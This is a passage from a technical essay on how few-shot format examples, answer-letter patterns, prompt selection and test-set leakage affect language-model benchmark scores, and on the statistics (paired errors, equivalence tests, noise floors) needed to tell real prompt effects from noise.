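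| Llama 2 7B Chat | 47.2 | 33.3 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 28.7 | 31.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.1 | 35.7 | 35.3 | 36.3 | 37.7 | 32.7 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 53.5 | 32.7 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.8 | 44.7 | 42.7 | 44.7 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 63.2 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 41.3 |
| Average | 58.8 | 39.0 | 35.8 | 38.2 | 38.1 | 38.4 |

Compared with the right baseline, scores fall by only 1.4 points on average, and 17 of the 44 match or exceed it. A score of about 40% on 300 questions has a standard error of 2.8 points, so most individual changes are too small to interpret.

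Llama 2 7B is the exception, losing 11.3 points with all-A examples and scoring 22.0%. A model that answers A nearly every time would score roughly the same, since A is the correct answer to 59 of the 300 questions (19.7%). Ten of the 11 models did at least slightly worse with all-A examples, so there may be a small general effect. A is the least common correct answer in these subjects, so a bias towards A would lower scores more than a bias towards any other letter.

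In a companion test, Alzahrani and colleagues also moved the correct answer of every test question to the same position as in the examples. A model that followed the examples would have scored 100%. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 66.3% when every answer was B but 16.7% when every answer was A. It also did much better with B than with A when it had no examples, so its own preference for B seems to have outweighed the pattern. Such preferences can affect comparisons between models. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, found that fixing the correct answer to one letter changed how models ranked on MMLU.

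With the baseline corrected, these results fit those in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on Llama 3. Meta's researchers also used MMLU and tried sets of examples whose answers were all A, all different, or split between two letters (A A B B and C C D D). They describe their pre-trained models as very robust to these changes, especially the largest, which has 405 billion parameters.

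But newer models can follow such a pattern very well when they have no other basis for choosing an answer. *ABCD* introduces NonsenseQA, a test made of random words. Each question is a string of 5 to 20 words, each of the four options has one to six, and the researchers chose the "correct" option at random. With five examples and the answers in random positions, all 13 open models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. The researchers then put the correct answer in the same position in every example and every test question, and repeated this for each position. Some models had median scores above 95%, and none averaged below 40%.

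A simple preference for one letter can't explain this, because it would still average 25% over the four positions, so the models must have been using the examples. gpt-oss-20b referred to the example answers in its reasoning, Qwen3-8B used them without mentioning them, and Gemma 3 27B exploited them only some of the time.

When the researchers replaced the option letters with dashes and asked for the full text of the answer, eight of the 13 models averaged about 25%. Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b stayed well above that.

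The two sets of results are compatible. On MMLU, a capable model usually has better evidence than the answer letters in a few examples, while in NonsenseQA those letters are the only evidence and the pattern always holds. If this explains the difference, pattern effects should be largest on questions the model can't answer, and an unbalanced example set would distort scores more on a very hard benchmark than on one the model has nearly mastered.

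Models don't always favor the labels they see in the examples. *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) used questions with the answers "True", "False" and "Unknown". When the "Unknown" example was removed from a set with one example of each, models answered "Unknown" more often, and accuracy rose slightly. If the models had been copying labels, they would have answered "Unknown" less often, so an evaluator can't predict the direction of a bias just by counting labels.

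### What a single example can teach

Suppose a physics benchmark has this question: "A thin hoop rolls from rest down a slope without slipping and drops 0.9 metres in height. How fast is it moving at the bottom?" To show the answer format, the evaluator includes a similar problem about a solid cylinder that drops 1.2 metres, with this solution: "The energy goes into both motion and rotation, so gh = ½v² + ¼v². With g = 10, v = 4.0. Answer: 4.0 m/s".

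The same reasoning gives gh = ½v² + ½v² for the hoop, so the answer is 3.0 m/s. The evaluator wanted the example to show only the "Answer:" line, but it also shows the reasoning needed to solve the hoop problem.

| What the example reveals | How it helps with the hoop |
|---|---|
| Technique | Some of the energy goes into rotation. A model that forgets this gets 4.2 m/s. |
| Convention | g is 10 and answers have one decimal place. A model using 9.8 might write 2.97, which an exact-match grader would reject. |
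| Expected complexity | One energy equation is enough, so the model needn't worry that the question leaves out the angle of the slope. |
| Typical size | Answers are a few metres per second, so a slip that gives 30 looks suspicious. |

An example can still help a model find the right method after its worked solution is deleted. If the cylinder question and its final answer stay in the prompt, the model can use them to test a method. The wrong method gives 4.9 instead of 4.0, and this mismatch can lead the model to look for the missing term.

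Wong and colleagues deliberately left the analysis method out of their prompts so that models would work one out from the examples. In one set of runs, they also gave models a Python interpreter and told them to run their code on the example spectra and compare the results with the example answers. Some of the example answers are smooth curves taken from noisy data, so a model can infer that its own curve should be smooth. These choices are appropriate for a benchmark explicitly presented as a test of three-shot analysis.

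The evaluator can easily fix the hoop problem by stating the value of g and the number of decimal places in the instruction, so that every version of the prompt includes them. The example can then be something like "How long is a 2.5-metre plank in centimetres? Answer: 250.0 cm", which shows the answer line, a unit and one decimal place but no mechanics.

### Choosing examples by their score

An evaluator who tries many example sets and keeps the best one will usually report too high a score. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) showed how much such selection can matter. Earlier researchers had often chosen their prompts using many extra labelled questions, then reported the result as learning from a few examples. Perez and colleagues tested how well a prompt would do if the researcher had only those few examples.

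They tested nine models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families on 41 kinds of fact, with five examples and about 12 possible wordings for each kind. One of their methods for choosing a wording was leave-one-out cross-validation. It puts four of the examples in the prompt, measures the probability the model assigns to the answer to the fifth, and repeats this until each example has been the fifth. It then selects the wording with the best total. Wordings chosen from the five examples scored 5 to 7 points below the best wording on average, and only slightly above a randomly chosen one.

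Perez and colleagues compared wordings and kept the examples the same, but choosing examples by score raises the same problem, for two reasons. The first is luck. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a model might answer 160 the same way whatever the examples are, and get each of the other 40 right or wrong at random with each new example set. The score would then have a standard deviation of 1.6 points across example sets. The best of ten sets would score about 2.4 points above the average, although none is better than the others, and that advantage would disappear on new questions.

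The other reason is that some sets do help, and a search by score will find them. The search favours examples that share a method with many test questions, or whose answer letters happen to suit the benchmark. This part of the gain can carry over to new questions of the same kind. But the evaluator has then chosen examples that help with the task, when format examples should only show how to present an answer. If the search used only one model, the chosen set may also give that model an unfair advantage over the others.

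### Taking examples from the test set

Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, tested how encouraging messages such as "This will be fun!" affected three open chat models on GSM8K. They had planned to use no examples, but the models didn't reliably answer in the required format without them. Four was the smallest number that worked consistently, so they used the last four questions in the GSM8K test set, assuming the models hadn't seen the test set in training.

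The four prompt examples came from the test set, but the models were scored on at most its first 100 questions, so no scored question was in its own prompt. Scoring the whole test set with the same examples would put four of more than 1,300 answers in the prompt, which could raise the score by at most 0.3 points. In an MMLU subject with 100 questions, five such examples could raise it by up to 5 points. Removing those exact questions from the scoring may not be enough, since a test set can contain several versions of one problem with different numbers.

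The study also shows why a prompt chosen for its score needs testing on new questions. The best of 60 encouraging messages for Llama 2 70B scored 70% on the 100 questions that Battle and Gollapudi used to pick it, but 39% on another 100 from the same benchmark. Picking the highest score explains only a small part of this gap, because the average message scored 66% on the first set.

### Screening rules

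An evaluator can catch most of these problems before running a model:

1. **Source.** Write the examples from scratch or take them from a training set. If one does come from the test set, remove it and any close variants from the scoring under every prompt, including the zero-shot one.
2. **Answers.** For open questions, choose example answers that are not correct for any test question. If the benchmark gives partial credit, make them different enough that a copied answer earns almost nothing. For lettered options, use each letter equally often and vary which one comes last.
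3. **Wording.** Reject an example that shares long runs of text with a test question.
4. **Topic.** Use a subject that the benchmark doesn't cover, but keep the answer type the same.
5. **Method.** Write down in one sentence the step that solves each example. Reject the example if that step would also solve or shorten a test question.
6. **Selection.** Fix the examples before looking at any scores. If that isn't possible, choose them on separate questions and report how many sets were tried.

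For the wording rule, evaluators can adapt the Llama 3 researchers' method for finding test questions in training data. For each test question, the researchers calculated the share of tokens that fell within eight-token runs also found in the training data. They counted the question as contaminated if that share passed a threshold set separately for each benchmark. Benchmarks with many contaminated questions didn't always show a large estimated gain in score. On HellaSwag, 85% of questions counted as contaminated and the estimated gain was 14 to 15 points, while on Natural Questions, 52% counted as contaminated and the estimated gain was less than 2 points.

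Checking for text overlap also misses shared methods. The shirt and coat problems share at most six consecutive words, so an eight-word rule doesn't flag them, even though the same division solves both. To apply the method rule, someone has to work through the examples and the test questions, or at least a good sample of them.

The outputs provide a further check for copying:

excess repetition = share of outputs that match an example answer − share of correct answers that match one

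For GPT-3 on LAMA, this was 50.2 − 24.7 = 25.5 points. If the evaluator has followed the rule on open answers, no correct answer matches an example, so any answer that does is wrong and probably copied. With a reasoning model, searching the written reasoning for references to the examples can also help. Finding none doesn't rule out copying, since Qwen3-8B used the answer positions without mentioning them.

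## What evaluators report about their own prompts

The experiments described so far mostly changed one thing at a time. Evaluators who publish scores usually run a single prompt and describe it in varying detail. Their reports show how prompting is done in practice, and some include comparisons relevant to format examples.

### OpenAI's case for plain instructions

OpenAI explained why it avoids examples in simple-evals, the open-source code it released to show how it got its published accuracy figures. It describes few-shot prompts, and role-playing prompts such as "You are an expert software programmer", as carryovers from testing base models and models that were worse at following instructions. It prefers a zero-shot prompt with a simple instruction, such as "Solve the following multiple choice problem", and lets the model reason in writing. It believes this better reflects how the models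 perform in realistic use.

That is an argument about realism, and OpenAI doesn't support it by comparing scores from prompts with and without examples. Its results table also shows an exception for DROP, a reading comprehension test, which uses three examples. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but DROP is scored by F1, so examples of short answers could easily help.

The table has a column for the prompt used to get each score. The entry is "unknown" for the Claude, Llama, Grok and Gemini models, whose scores come from other reports. So even in a table made for transparency, a reader can't tell whether two companies' models were tested under similar conditions.

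In July 2025, OpenAI stopped updating simple-evals for new models and results, though the repository still hosts the code for three benchmarks. Its results table ends with models such as o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, so it doesn't show how OpenAI tests its 2026 models.

### The same benchmark in four libraries

In *Why benchmarking is hard* (December 2025), Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own model evaluations, compared how four code libraries ask the questions in GPQA Diamond. The settings include the system message, a standing instruction placed before the user's text, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.

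| Library | How the prompt asks for the answer | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | No format rule, but ends with "Let's think step by step" | None | 0 |
| simple-evals | Last line must be "Answer:" and a letter; also asks for step-by-step thinking | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Express the final answer as A, B, C or D | None | 1 |
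| openbench (Groq) | Same last line as simple-evals, with no request to think step by step | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

None of these templates contains a sample answer. Epoch then ran gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Scores varied about as much when Epoch repeated the test with the same implementation.

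As in the layout experiments, older models were more sensitive to prompt format. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how different implementations of MMLU gave widely different scores and changed the models' ranking. An evaluator at Hugging Face later reported that changing only the prompt format produced a 10-point range in a single model's scores.

But Epoch's result doesn't rule out an effect from the prompt. Six points on GPQA Diamond is only about 12 of its 198 questions, and a test that small can easily miss a real difference of three or four points. Epoch also varied the temperature along with the prompt. None of the templates had examples, so the result can't show what adding them would do.

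Epoch found much larger differences in agentic tests, where a model works through a task in many steps using tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, switching the scaffold (the software that runs the model) changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch takes this as a sign that prompts matter more in agentic tests. That may be true, but a scaffold also determines which tools the model has, and better tools alone could produce the whole difference.

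### When an outside test disagrees with the developer

Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, give or take 3 points. Epoch believes that different evaluation settings caused the gap, but it can't say which ones, because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature. Differences in the prompt, temperature, parser or method of combining several attempts could each have contributed. To find out, Epoch would have to start from Anthropic's exact settings and change them one by one.

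Some of the gap could come from Epoch's scoring, which gives no marks for an answer that isn't in the form "Answer:" followed by a letter. Three older models scored between 13% and 15% under this rule, well below the 25% expected from guessing, and Epoch attributes this to bad formatting. Epoch publishes its task code and lets readers see the models' GPQA outputs online, so they could count how many of Claude's answers the parser rejected.

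Gaps this large seem to be unusual. Epoch AI later compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own for the best-performing model from each of eight developers. The largest difference was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and none was statistically significant. GPT-5's published score was 85.7%, and Epoch AI's was 84.5%. The comparison could detect only differences of about four to six points or more, depending on the model, so it could have missed smaller prompt effects. It is still decent evidence that developers don't routinely use special prompts to inflate their GPQA Diamond scores.

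### TruthfulQA's six examples

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) shows how a score can be called zero-shot even when the prompt contains several examples. Its 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, are written to elicit popular misconceptions. The standard prompt puts six solved questions before the test question. Five are ordinary, such as where the 1992 Olympics took place. The other asks for the square root of banana and has the answer "I have no comment."

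Lin and colleagues took their prompt, which contains six example questions, from OpenAI's documentation, with minor formatting changes. They call the setting zero-shot because none of the six comes from TruthfulQA, and "true zero-shot" because they also didn't tune the prompt or other settings on TruthfulQA questions. They describe the examples as trivia questions unlike the benchmark's in style and content. They recommend that others use the same prompt to make scores comparable, and suspect that using examples from TruthfulQA would make a model seem more truthful than it is in real use.

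These are good precautions against leaking answers and against choosing a prompt for its score, but they don't establish that the examples have no effect on the model's behaviour. By the usual definition, this is a six-shot prompt. The banana example is particularly concerning because Lin and colleagues count "I have no comment" as a true answer, so a model could raise its score by copying that reply. They therefore also report how many answers are informative.

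They tried several other prompts on the largest GPT-3 model. The table gives the percentage of answers that human graders judged true, informative, or both.

| Prompt | True | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 28.9 | 94.0 | 23.4 |
| Standard: six trivia examples | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |
| Helpful: the same six, plus an instruction to avoid myths and to decline when unsure | 58.1 | 63.3 | 21.4 |
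| Harmful: three examples answered by a conspiracy theorist | 12.5 | 97.7 | 10.9 |

GPT-3 gave a lower share of true answers with the standard examples than with no prompt. More of its answers were informative with the examples, so it didn't often copy the refusal either. It declined regularly only when given an explicit instruction.

However, part of the 8.5-point drop comes from how Lin and colleagues built the benchmark. They tested candidate questions on the same GPT-3 model and prompt, and removed those the model consistently got right. The 437 questions that remained were therefore chosen partly because the model failed them under the standard prompt. The researchers wrote the other 380 without this filter. On a finer scale that gives partial credit for truth, the model scored 6.6 points lower with the standard prompt than with no prompt on the whole benchmark, but only 3.1 points lower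 on the unfiltered questions.

TruthfulQA's harmful prompt is close to a swap test because it keeps the standard prompt's question-and-answer layout but changes the content. The share of answers that were both true and informative was 18.2% with the standard prompt and 10.9% with the harmful one. The comparison is imperfect because the harmful prompt has three examples instead of six, and they are about conspiracies, which TruthfulQA also covers. It still shows that the content of examples from outside a benchmark can change the score. A second set of six harmless trivia questions, or the original set without the banana question, would have been a better test of the standard prompt.

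The prompt may have contributed to TruthfulQA's best-known finding, that larger models were less truthful. The smallest GPT-3 model gave true answers 37.0% of the time and the largest 20.4%, but the smallest model's answers were also less often informative (72.7% against 97.6%). If small models copied "I have no comment" from the prompt more often, the prompt would have created part of the trend. Lin and colleagues compared prompts only on the largest model, so this is untested. Copying probably isn't the whole explanation, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version where they couldn't decline to answer, although that version used the standard prompt too.

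The "0-shot" label later caused confusion. A contributor named Clémentine added a note to the description of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard saying that "0-shot" TruthfulQA in lm-evaluation-harness is at least a six-shot task. The program inserts the six examples even when the user sets the number of examples to zero.

### Benchmarks published in 2026

Some recent evaluators test their examples. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tests Phi-3.5-mini, a small older model, with zero, two and four examples on Civil Comments, a set of True-or-False questions about online comments. Without examples or a system message, almost none of the answers were readable. Adding examples largely fixed this, but also pulled the model towards answering True half the time, matching the balance in the examples. Only 10.8% of the labels in the real data are True, so a model that answered True to exactly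 half the questions could score at most 60.8%, however well it understood the comments.

A system message telling the model to answer only True or False worked better. With it, accuracy stayed about the same regardless of the number of examples, so the researchers used the message and dropped the examples. This small experiment is useful for evaluators considering format examples because it compares them with a direct instruction and checks the mix of answers as well as the parse rate.

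*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about civil time (clock and calendar time), also reports format compliance separately from accuracy. It includes a zero-shot prompt with fuller output rules and prompts with two, four and eight examples of the same type as the test question. A LLaMA model failed to produce usable answers zero-shot but scored 36.8% with two examples and 42.2% with eight. Phi-4 rose from 41.0% with four examples to 46.4% with eight, while Mistral went from 36.0% to 35.8%.

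The paper concludes that examples help beyond surface formatting. That is plausible, because examples of the same type as the test problems can show a method. But the paper's evidence is that many correctly formatted answers were still wrong, which shows that the problems are hard but is not evidence that the examples taught anything. A better check would be whether accuracy rose on questions whose answers were readable under both prompts.

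For models tested through an online service, 22 of 500 questions had no prediction with two examples, 44 with four and 88 with eight. The researchers counted all of these as wrong, so the highest possible score with eight examples was 82.4%. Anyone comparing these scores could mistake the effect of missing predictions for harm done by the examples.

Examples can still greatly affect how recent commercial models perform on an unusual task. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) tests models on writing prompts for a team of AI agents. The researchers hand-picked examples whose team structure, roles and content differed from those in the test questions. One worked example raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate by 80 percentage points in one small test and by 30 in another. The researchers chose models with weak zero-shot results, which left a lot of room for improvement, and the gains don't show whether Gemini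 learned the expected layout or how to do the task. But an evaluator can't assume that an example will have no effect on a 2026 model's score just because its topic differs from the test questions.

Other benchmarks publish their prompts but do little to test them. Wong and colleagues released their spectrum questions with the three example spectra included in each. They argue that examples make a score depend less on the evaluator's skill at eliciting good answers, which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's view. They couldn't separate the effect of the number of examples from that of prompt length, because the spectra take up about 100,000 tokens and removing one would also shorten the prompt. A swap test would avoid this problem, since replacing the three spectra with others of the same size would keep the length constant.

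Sánchez and colleagues print the full prompts for their linguistics test, where strict parsing lowered some leading models' scores by many points. Their template shows the answer format with placeholders such as "your final answer only" and contains no sample answer. On an older benchmark, they also tested asking for an explanation as well as an answer, and found no substantial effect on the top models they sent to the jury.

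A template avoids giving away a method, but models can misread it. Berriche and colleagues found that four of ten models misread a placeholder in the answer template of CyberMetric, a cybersecurity benchmark. One copied the placeholder and two mostly returned nothing. The four scored a median of 81 points below comparable models, and all of them gave valid answers once the researchers removed the placeholder.

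Evaluators may not need either device for many current models. *OpenExempt* (2026), a legal reasoning benchmark, reports that GPT-5 returned malformed JSON 0.03% of the time and Gemma 3, the worst of the 13 models tested, 2.54% of the time. Repairing every malformed answer could therefore add at most about 2.5 points to any model's score. If format examples raised a score by 10 points on such a benchmark, most of the gain would have to come from something other than better formatting.

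### When several settings change together

Full disclosure is still uncommon. Berriche and colleagues looked for nine settings in each of their eight cybersecurity benchmarks, including the prompt template, the temperature and the parsing rule. They couldn't reproduce 44 of the 72 settings from the documentation alone. Documentation can also be wrong. The CyberMetric paper describes random sampling at temperature 1, but the released program in effect always picks the most probable token. One model's scores under the two methods differed by 40 points, and 274 of its 500 answers changed between right and wrong.

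When Berriche and colleagues standardised the settings, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. That is good evidence that the settings matter as a group, but we can't tell from it how much the prompts contributed, because the prompt, the output limit and the parser often changed together.

Among the baselines that Sánchez and colleagues tested, a model with 3.35 billion parameters and a detailed prompt scored 8.1, while one with 7 billion parameters and a minimal prompt scored 7.1. They take this as a sign that careful prompt design lets a smaller model beat a larger one. But the two models were also trained differently, and the smaller one was built to be multilingual, which could matter in a linguistics contest.

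Their analysis of the contest entries is more convincing because it compares runs by the same team with and without a technique. Runs that asked for JSON output scored 4.7 points lower on average across ten teams, and runs that retried or reformatted answers scored 1.4 points higher across 14 teams. However, a team could have changed other parts of its program between runs.

The company that hosts a model can also affect the results. Epoch ran open models through several providers and found that some cut responses short or returned empty ones. One provider didn't receive the requested reasoning level, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three levels. If an evaluator runs the zero-shot test with one provider and the few-shot test with another, a fault like this could look like an effect of the examples.

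Readers often can't make up for missing prompt details by comparing developers' scores. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when announcing 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% appeared in only one developer's announcements, so for most of them the announcements don't provide a second developer's score to compare, let alone one with a known prompt.

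A published report can show what a model scored under a particular prompt, and if the evaluator releases the outputs, readers can re-score them. To learn how different examples would have affected the score, someone has to run the model again and change only the examples.

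## Telling a real effect from noise

Two runs of a benchmark with different examples in the prompt will usually produce slightly different scores, even when the examples have no effect. Similar scores don't rule out an effect either, because the test may have been too small to detect it. An evaluator who hopes to show that the examples are harmless can more easily miss a real effect than mistake noise for one.

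### The error in a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from an endless imagined supply of similar questions. The model has some true score on the whole supply, and its score on the sample will be a little higher or lower. The standard error is the typical size of that gap. For a model that gets a share p of n questions right, it is

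SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 77% on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) = 0.030, or 3.0 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 71% to 83%.

A reader comparing two such scores from separate reports has to combine their errors, which gives √(3.0² + 3.0²) = 4.2 points. This calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. If both runs used the same questions, a sample that happened to be easy would raise both scores, so the true error of the difference is smaller.

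### Comparing two prompts question by question

A paired comparison removes this shared luck. Let b be the number of questions the model gets right only under prompt A, and c the number it gets right only under prompt B. Each question then has a difference of +1, −1 or 0, and the average is the estimated effect:

difference = (b − c) / n

The square of each difference is 1 for a discordant question and 0 for any other, so the average square is (b + c)/n. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average. Dividing it by n and taking the square root gives the standard error:

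SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 10% of 198 questions discordant and no net difference, this is √(0.10 / 198), or about 2.2 points, roughly half the unpaired figure. Questions that the model gets right under both prompts, or wrong under both, add nothing to b + c. A hard benchmark can therefore give a more precise comparison than an easy one, if fewer answers change. (For tasks with partial credit, the evaluator divides the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences by √n.)

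Pairing reduces the error less when comparing two different models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated paired errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the error of a difference is usually about the same as the error of one score. At 77% on 198 questions, that would be 3.0 points, which means one model is right and the other wrong on about 18% of questions. Two prompts given to one model should usually disagree less often than that, but an evaluator has to count the disagreements to know.

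### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a model gets 14 of the 198 questions right only with the examples and 6 only without them. The examples appear to add 4.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.2, so the 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 8.4. McNemar's exact test is safer when the results differ on so few questions. It assumes that each of these 20 questions was equally likely to favor either prompt, in which case a split at least this uneven would occur 12% of the time.

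The evaluator could truthfully report no significant difference, but the data are also compatible with the examples adding 8 points, so they are poor evidence that the examples are harmless. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* calls it a long-recognised mistake to treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. It suggests the mistake persists partly because researchers often need to show that an effect is negligible, and an ordinary significance test can't do that.

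An equivalence test can show that a difference in scores is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual version, called two one-sided tests. The evaluator first chooses an equivalence margin m, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. One test checks whether the data rule out a true difference of −m or lower, and the other checks whether they rule out +m or higher. If both succeed at the 5% level, the evaluator can say that the difference is smaller than m. In practice, the evaluator checks whether the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the observed difference, lies entirely between −m and +m.

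The eight-shot GSM8K comparison for Llama 3.1 8B, described earlier, passes this test with a 2-point margin. Of the 1,319 test questions, the model answered 92 correctly only with the examples and 91 correctly only without them. The difference is 0.1 points, with a standard error of 1.0 and a 90% interval from −1.6 to 1.8.

A significance test and an equivalence test check for different things, and *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* points out that both can succeed or both can fail. Both fail in the 14-to-6 case if the equivalence margin is below about 8 points. Both succeed in *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean. Four models scored significantly differently in the two languages on 900 matched puzzles, but no gap exceeded 4.8 points, well within the benchmark's equivalence margin of 10 points.

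A 10-point margin suited the broad difficulty bands in that benchmark, but it would be far too wide for format examples. On MMLU, examples from the right subject added about 2 points more than examples from an unrelated one, and an evaluator using a 10-point margin would have called that difference negligible. The evaluator also has to fix the margin before seeing the results, or they will tend to widen it until the result falls within it.

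Few people state a margin in advance, meaning the largest score difference they would still count as equivalent. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, stored in less memory, performs as well as the original. None of them stated a margin in advance. Singh also reanalysed 1,707 public comparisons of compressed and original models using a 2-point margin, and about 71% established neither a difference nor equivalence. In 145 comparisons the two scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right.

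### How many questions an equivalence test needs

Suppose the examples truly make no difference, and a share d of questions is discordant. The standard error is then √(d/n), and the test succeeds if the estimated difference falls within m − 1.645 × SE of zero. The estimate can miss on either side, so the chance of success, called the power, is

power = 2Φ(m/SE − 1.645) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For 80% power, Φ has to be 0.9, which requires m/SE − 1.645 = 1.28. So m has to be about 2.93 standard errors, and

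n = 2.93² × d / m² ≈ 8.56 × d / m²

If 10% of questions are discordant and the margin is 2 points, n is 8.56 × 0.10 / 0.02², or about 2,140 questions. The table gives approximate numbers for other cases.

| Discordant questions | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,280 | 1,070 | 480 |
| 10% | 8,560 | 2,140 | 950 |
| 15% | 12,850 | 3,210 | 1,430 |
| 20% | 17,130 | 4,280 | 1,900 |

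Singh gives smaller numbers for the same purpose because the formula there uses 0.84 instead of 1.28. Using 0.84 would be right if the estimate could miss on only one side. When the true difference is zero, it can miss on either side, so the roughly 1,550 questions that the formula gives for the 10% case provide only 60% power.

Even the larger numbers are optimistic, because they apply only if the examples have no effect. If the examples truly add 1 point, showing that the two scores differ by less than 2 points takes about 6,200 questions for the same power. With 10% discordance, a single run of GPQA Diamond can't show a difference of less than 2 points. Its 90% interval would extend 3.7 points either way, so the test would fail even if the two scores were identical. An evaluator can report that interval, but shouldn't call the scores equivalent.

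### When the same prompt gives different answers

Evaluators often generate a model's answers with some randomness, so the model can get the same question right in one run and wrong in the next. Wang calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from testing on one sample of questions rather than another.

Rerunning a benchmark measures only prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to the same questions. Wang gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets a random 50 right and another a random 52. If both models always repeat their answers, every rerun will show the same 2-question lead. But another 100 questions could easily reverse it, because each model's number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5. The spread across reruns is the right measure if the evaluator only cares about the score on these exact questions.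 To claim that the format examples are harmless on this kind of question, the evaluator also has to allow for data noise, the variation that comes from which questions were chosen.

Repeated runs do help, because averaging reduces the prediction noise. If the model answers each question K times under each prompt, the variance of the estimated difference is

(ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n

Here ω² measures how much the true effect of switching prompts varies from question to question, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average random variances of one answer under prompts A and B. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about 13 points with one answer per question and 7.5 with ten. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6, because more answers don't reduce ω².

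Miller's value for ω² is appropriate for comparing two different models. For two prompts given to one model, ω² should usually be smaller, so sampling each question repeatedly should help more. Wang's closest case is a pair of training runs started from the same version of a model, where the data noise was only about a sixth of the prediction noise. In that case, 36 answers per question would reduce the standard error to about a quarter of what it is with one answer.

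Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero as a shortcut for reducing noise, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. At zero, a model that gets a true-or-false question right 60% of the time would get it right every time, and one that gets it right 40% of the time would always get it wrong. This removes the randomness within questions but increases the differences between them. It can also change the average score, which rises from 67% to 75% in one of Miller's examples.

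Ten answers to each of 198 questions are not 1,980 independent observations. If the model always repeats itself, the extra answers contain no new information, and treating them as new questions would make the standard error √10, or about 3.2, times too small. The simple remedy is to average the answers to each question first and treat that average as one observation. The same problem arises when several questions share a passage or are translations of one another. Miller's clustered standard error for a paired difference handles these cases. It adds up the deviations from the average difference within each group g, squares each total, and then sums the squares:

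SE = √( Σ_g (sum of deviations in group g)² ) / n

DROP has many questions about each passage, and in Miller's figures for Anthropic models, the clustered standard error of a DROP score was three times the ordinary one. MGSM repeats the same maths problems in ten languages, and its clustered standard error was nearly twice the ordinary one.

### Comparing the base prompt with itself

An evaluator can measure prediction noise by running the base prompt twice and comparing the results as if they came from different prompts. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses such a null test to study whether further training changes a model's behaviour. Kaplan also uses six paraphrases of most questions, and treats each question, not each paraphrase, as the independent unit.

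Comparing two runs of the base prompt gives a noise floor for judging the effect of format examples. Suppose the base prompt and a prompt with new examples disagree on 10% of questions. That is weak evidence that the examples had an effect if two runs of the base prompt already disagree on 8%. Kaplan quotes earlier measurements in which the answers of unchanged versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed between runs 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, respectively. With only one run per prompt, as in the experiments by Romanou and colleagues, an evaluator can't separate this randomness from the effect of the prompt.

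If the evaluator runs both prompts twice, the excess over the noise floor has an exact meaning. Let p and q be a model's chances of getting a question right under the two prompts. The expected disagreement between the prompts is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and the average disagreement of each prompt with itself is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting gives

excess disagreement = average of (p − q)²

In the example, if the new prompt also disagrees with itself on 8% of questions, the excess is 2%. The square root of 0.02 is 0.14, so the new examples typically change the chance of a correct answer by about 14 points. The change could be up on some questions and down on others, leaving the total score the same. But on 198 questions, an excess of 2% is only about four questions, so a reliable estimate requires a large benchmark or many runs.

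The null test can also reveal mistakes in the procedure. If two runs of the base prompt differ by far more than the standard error predicts, the service may have changed the model between runs, or the evaluator may have overlooked clustering when calculating the standard error.

### From a few prompts to many

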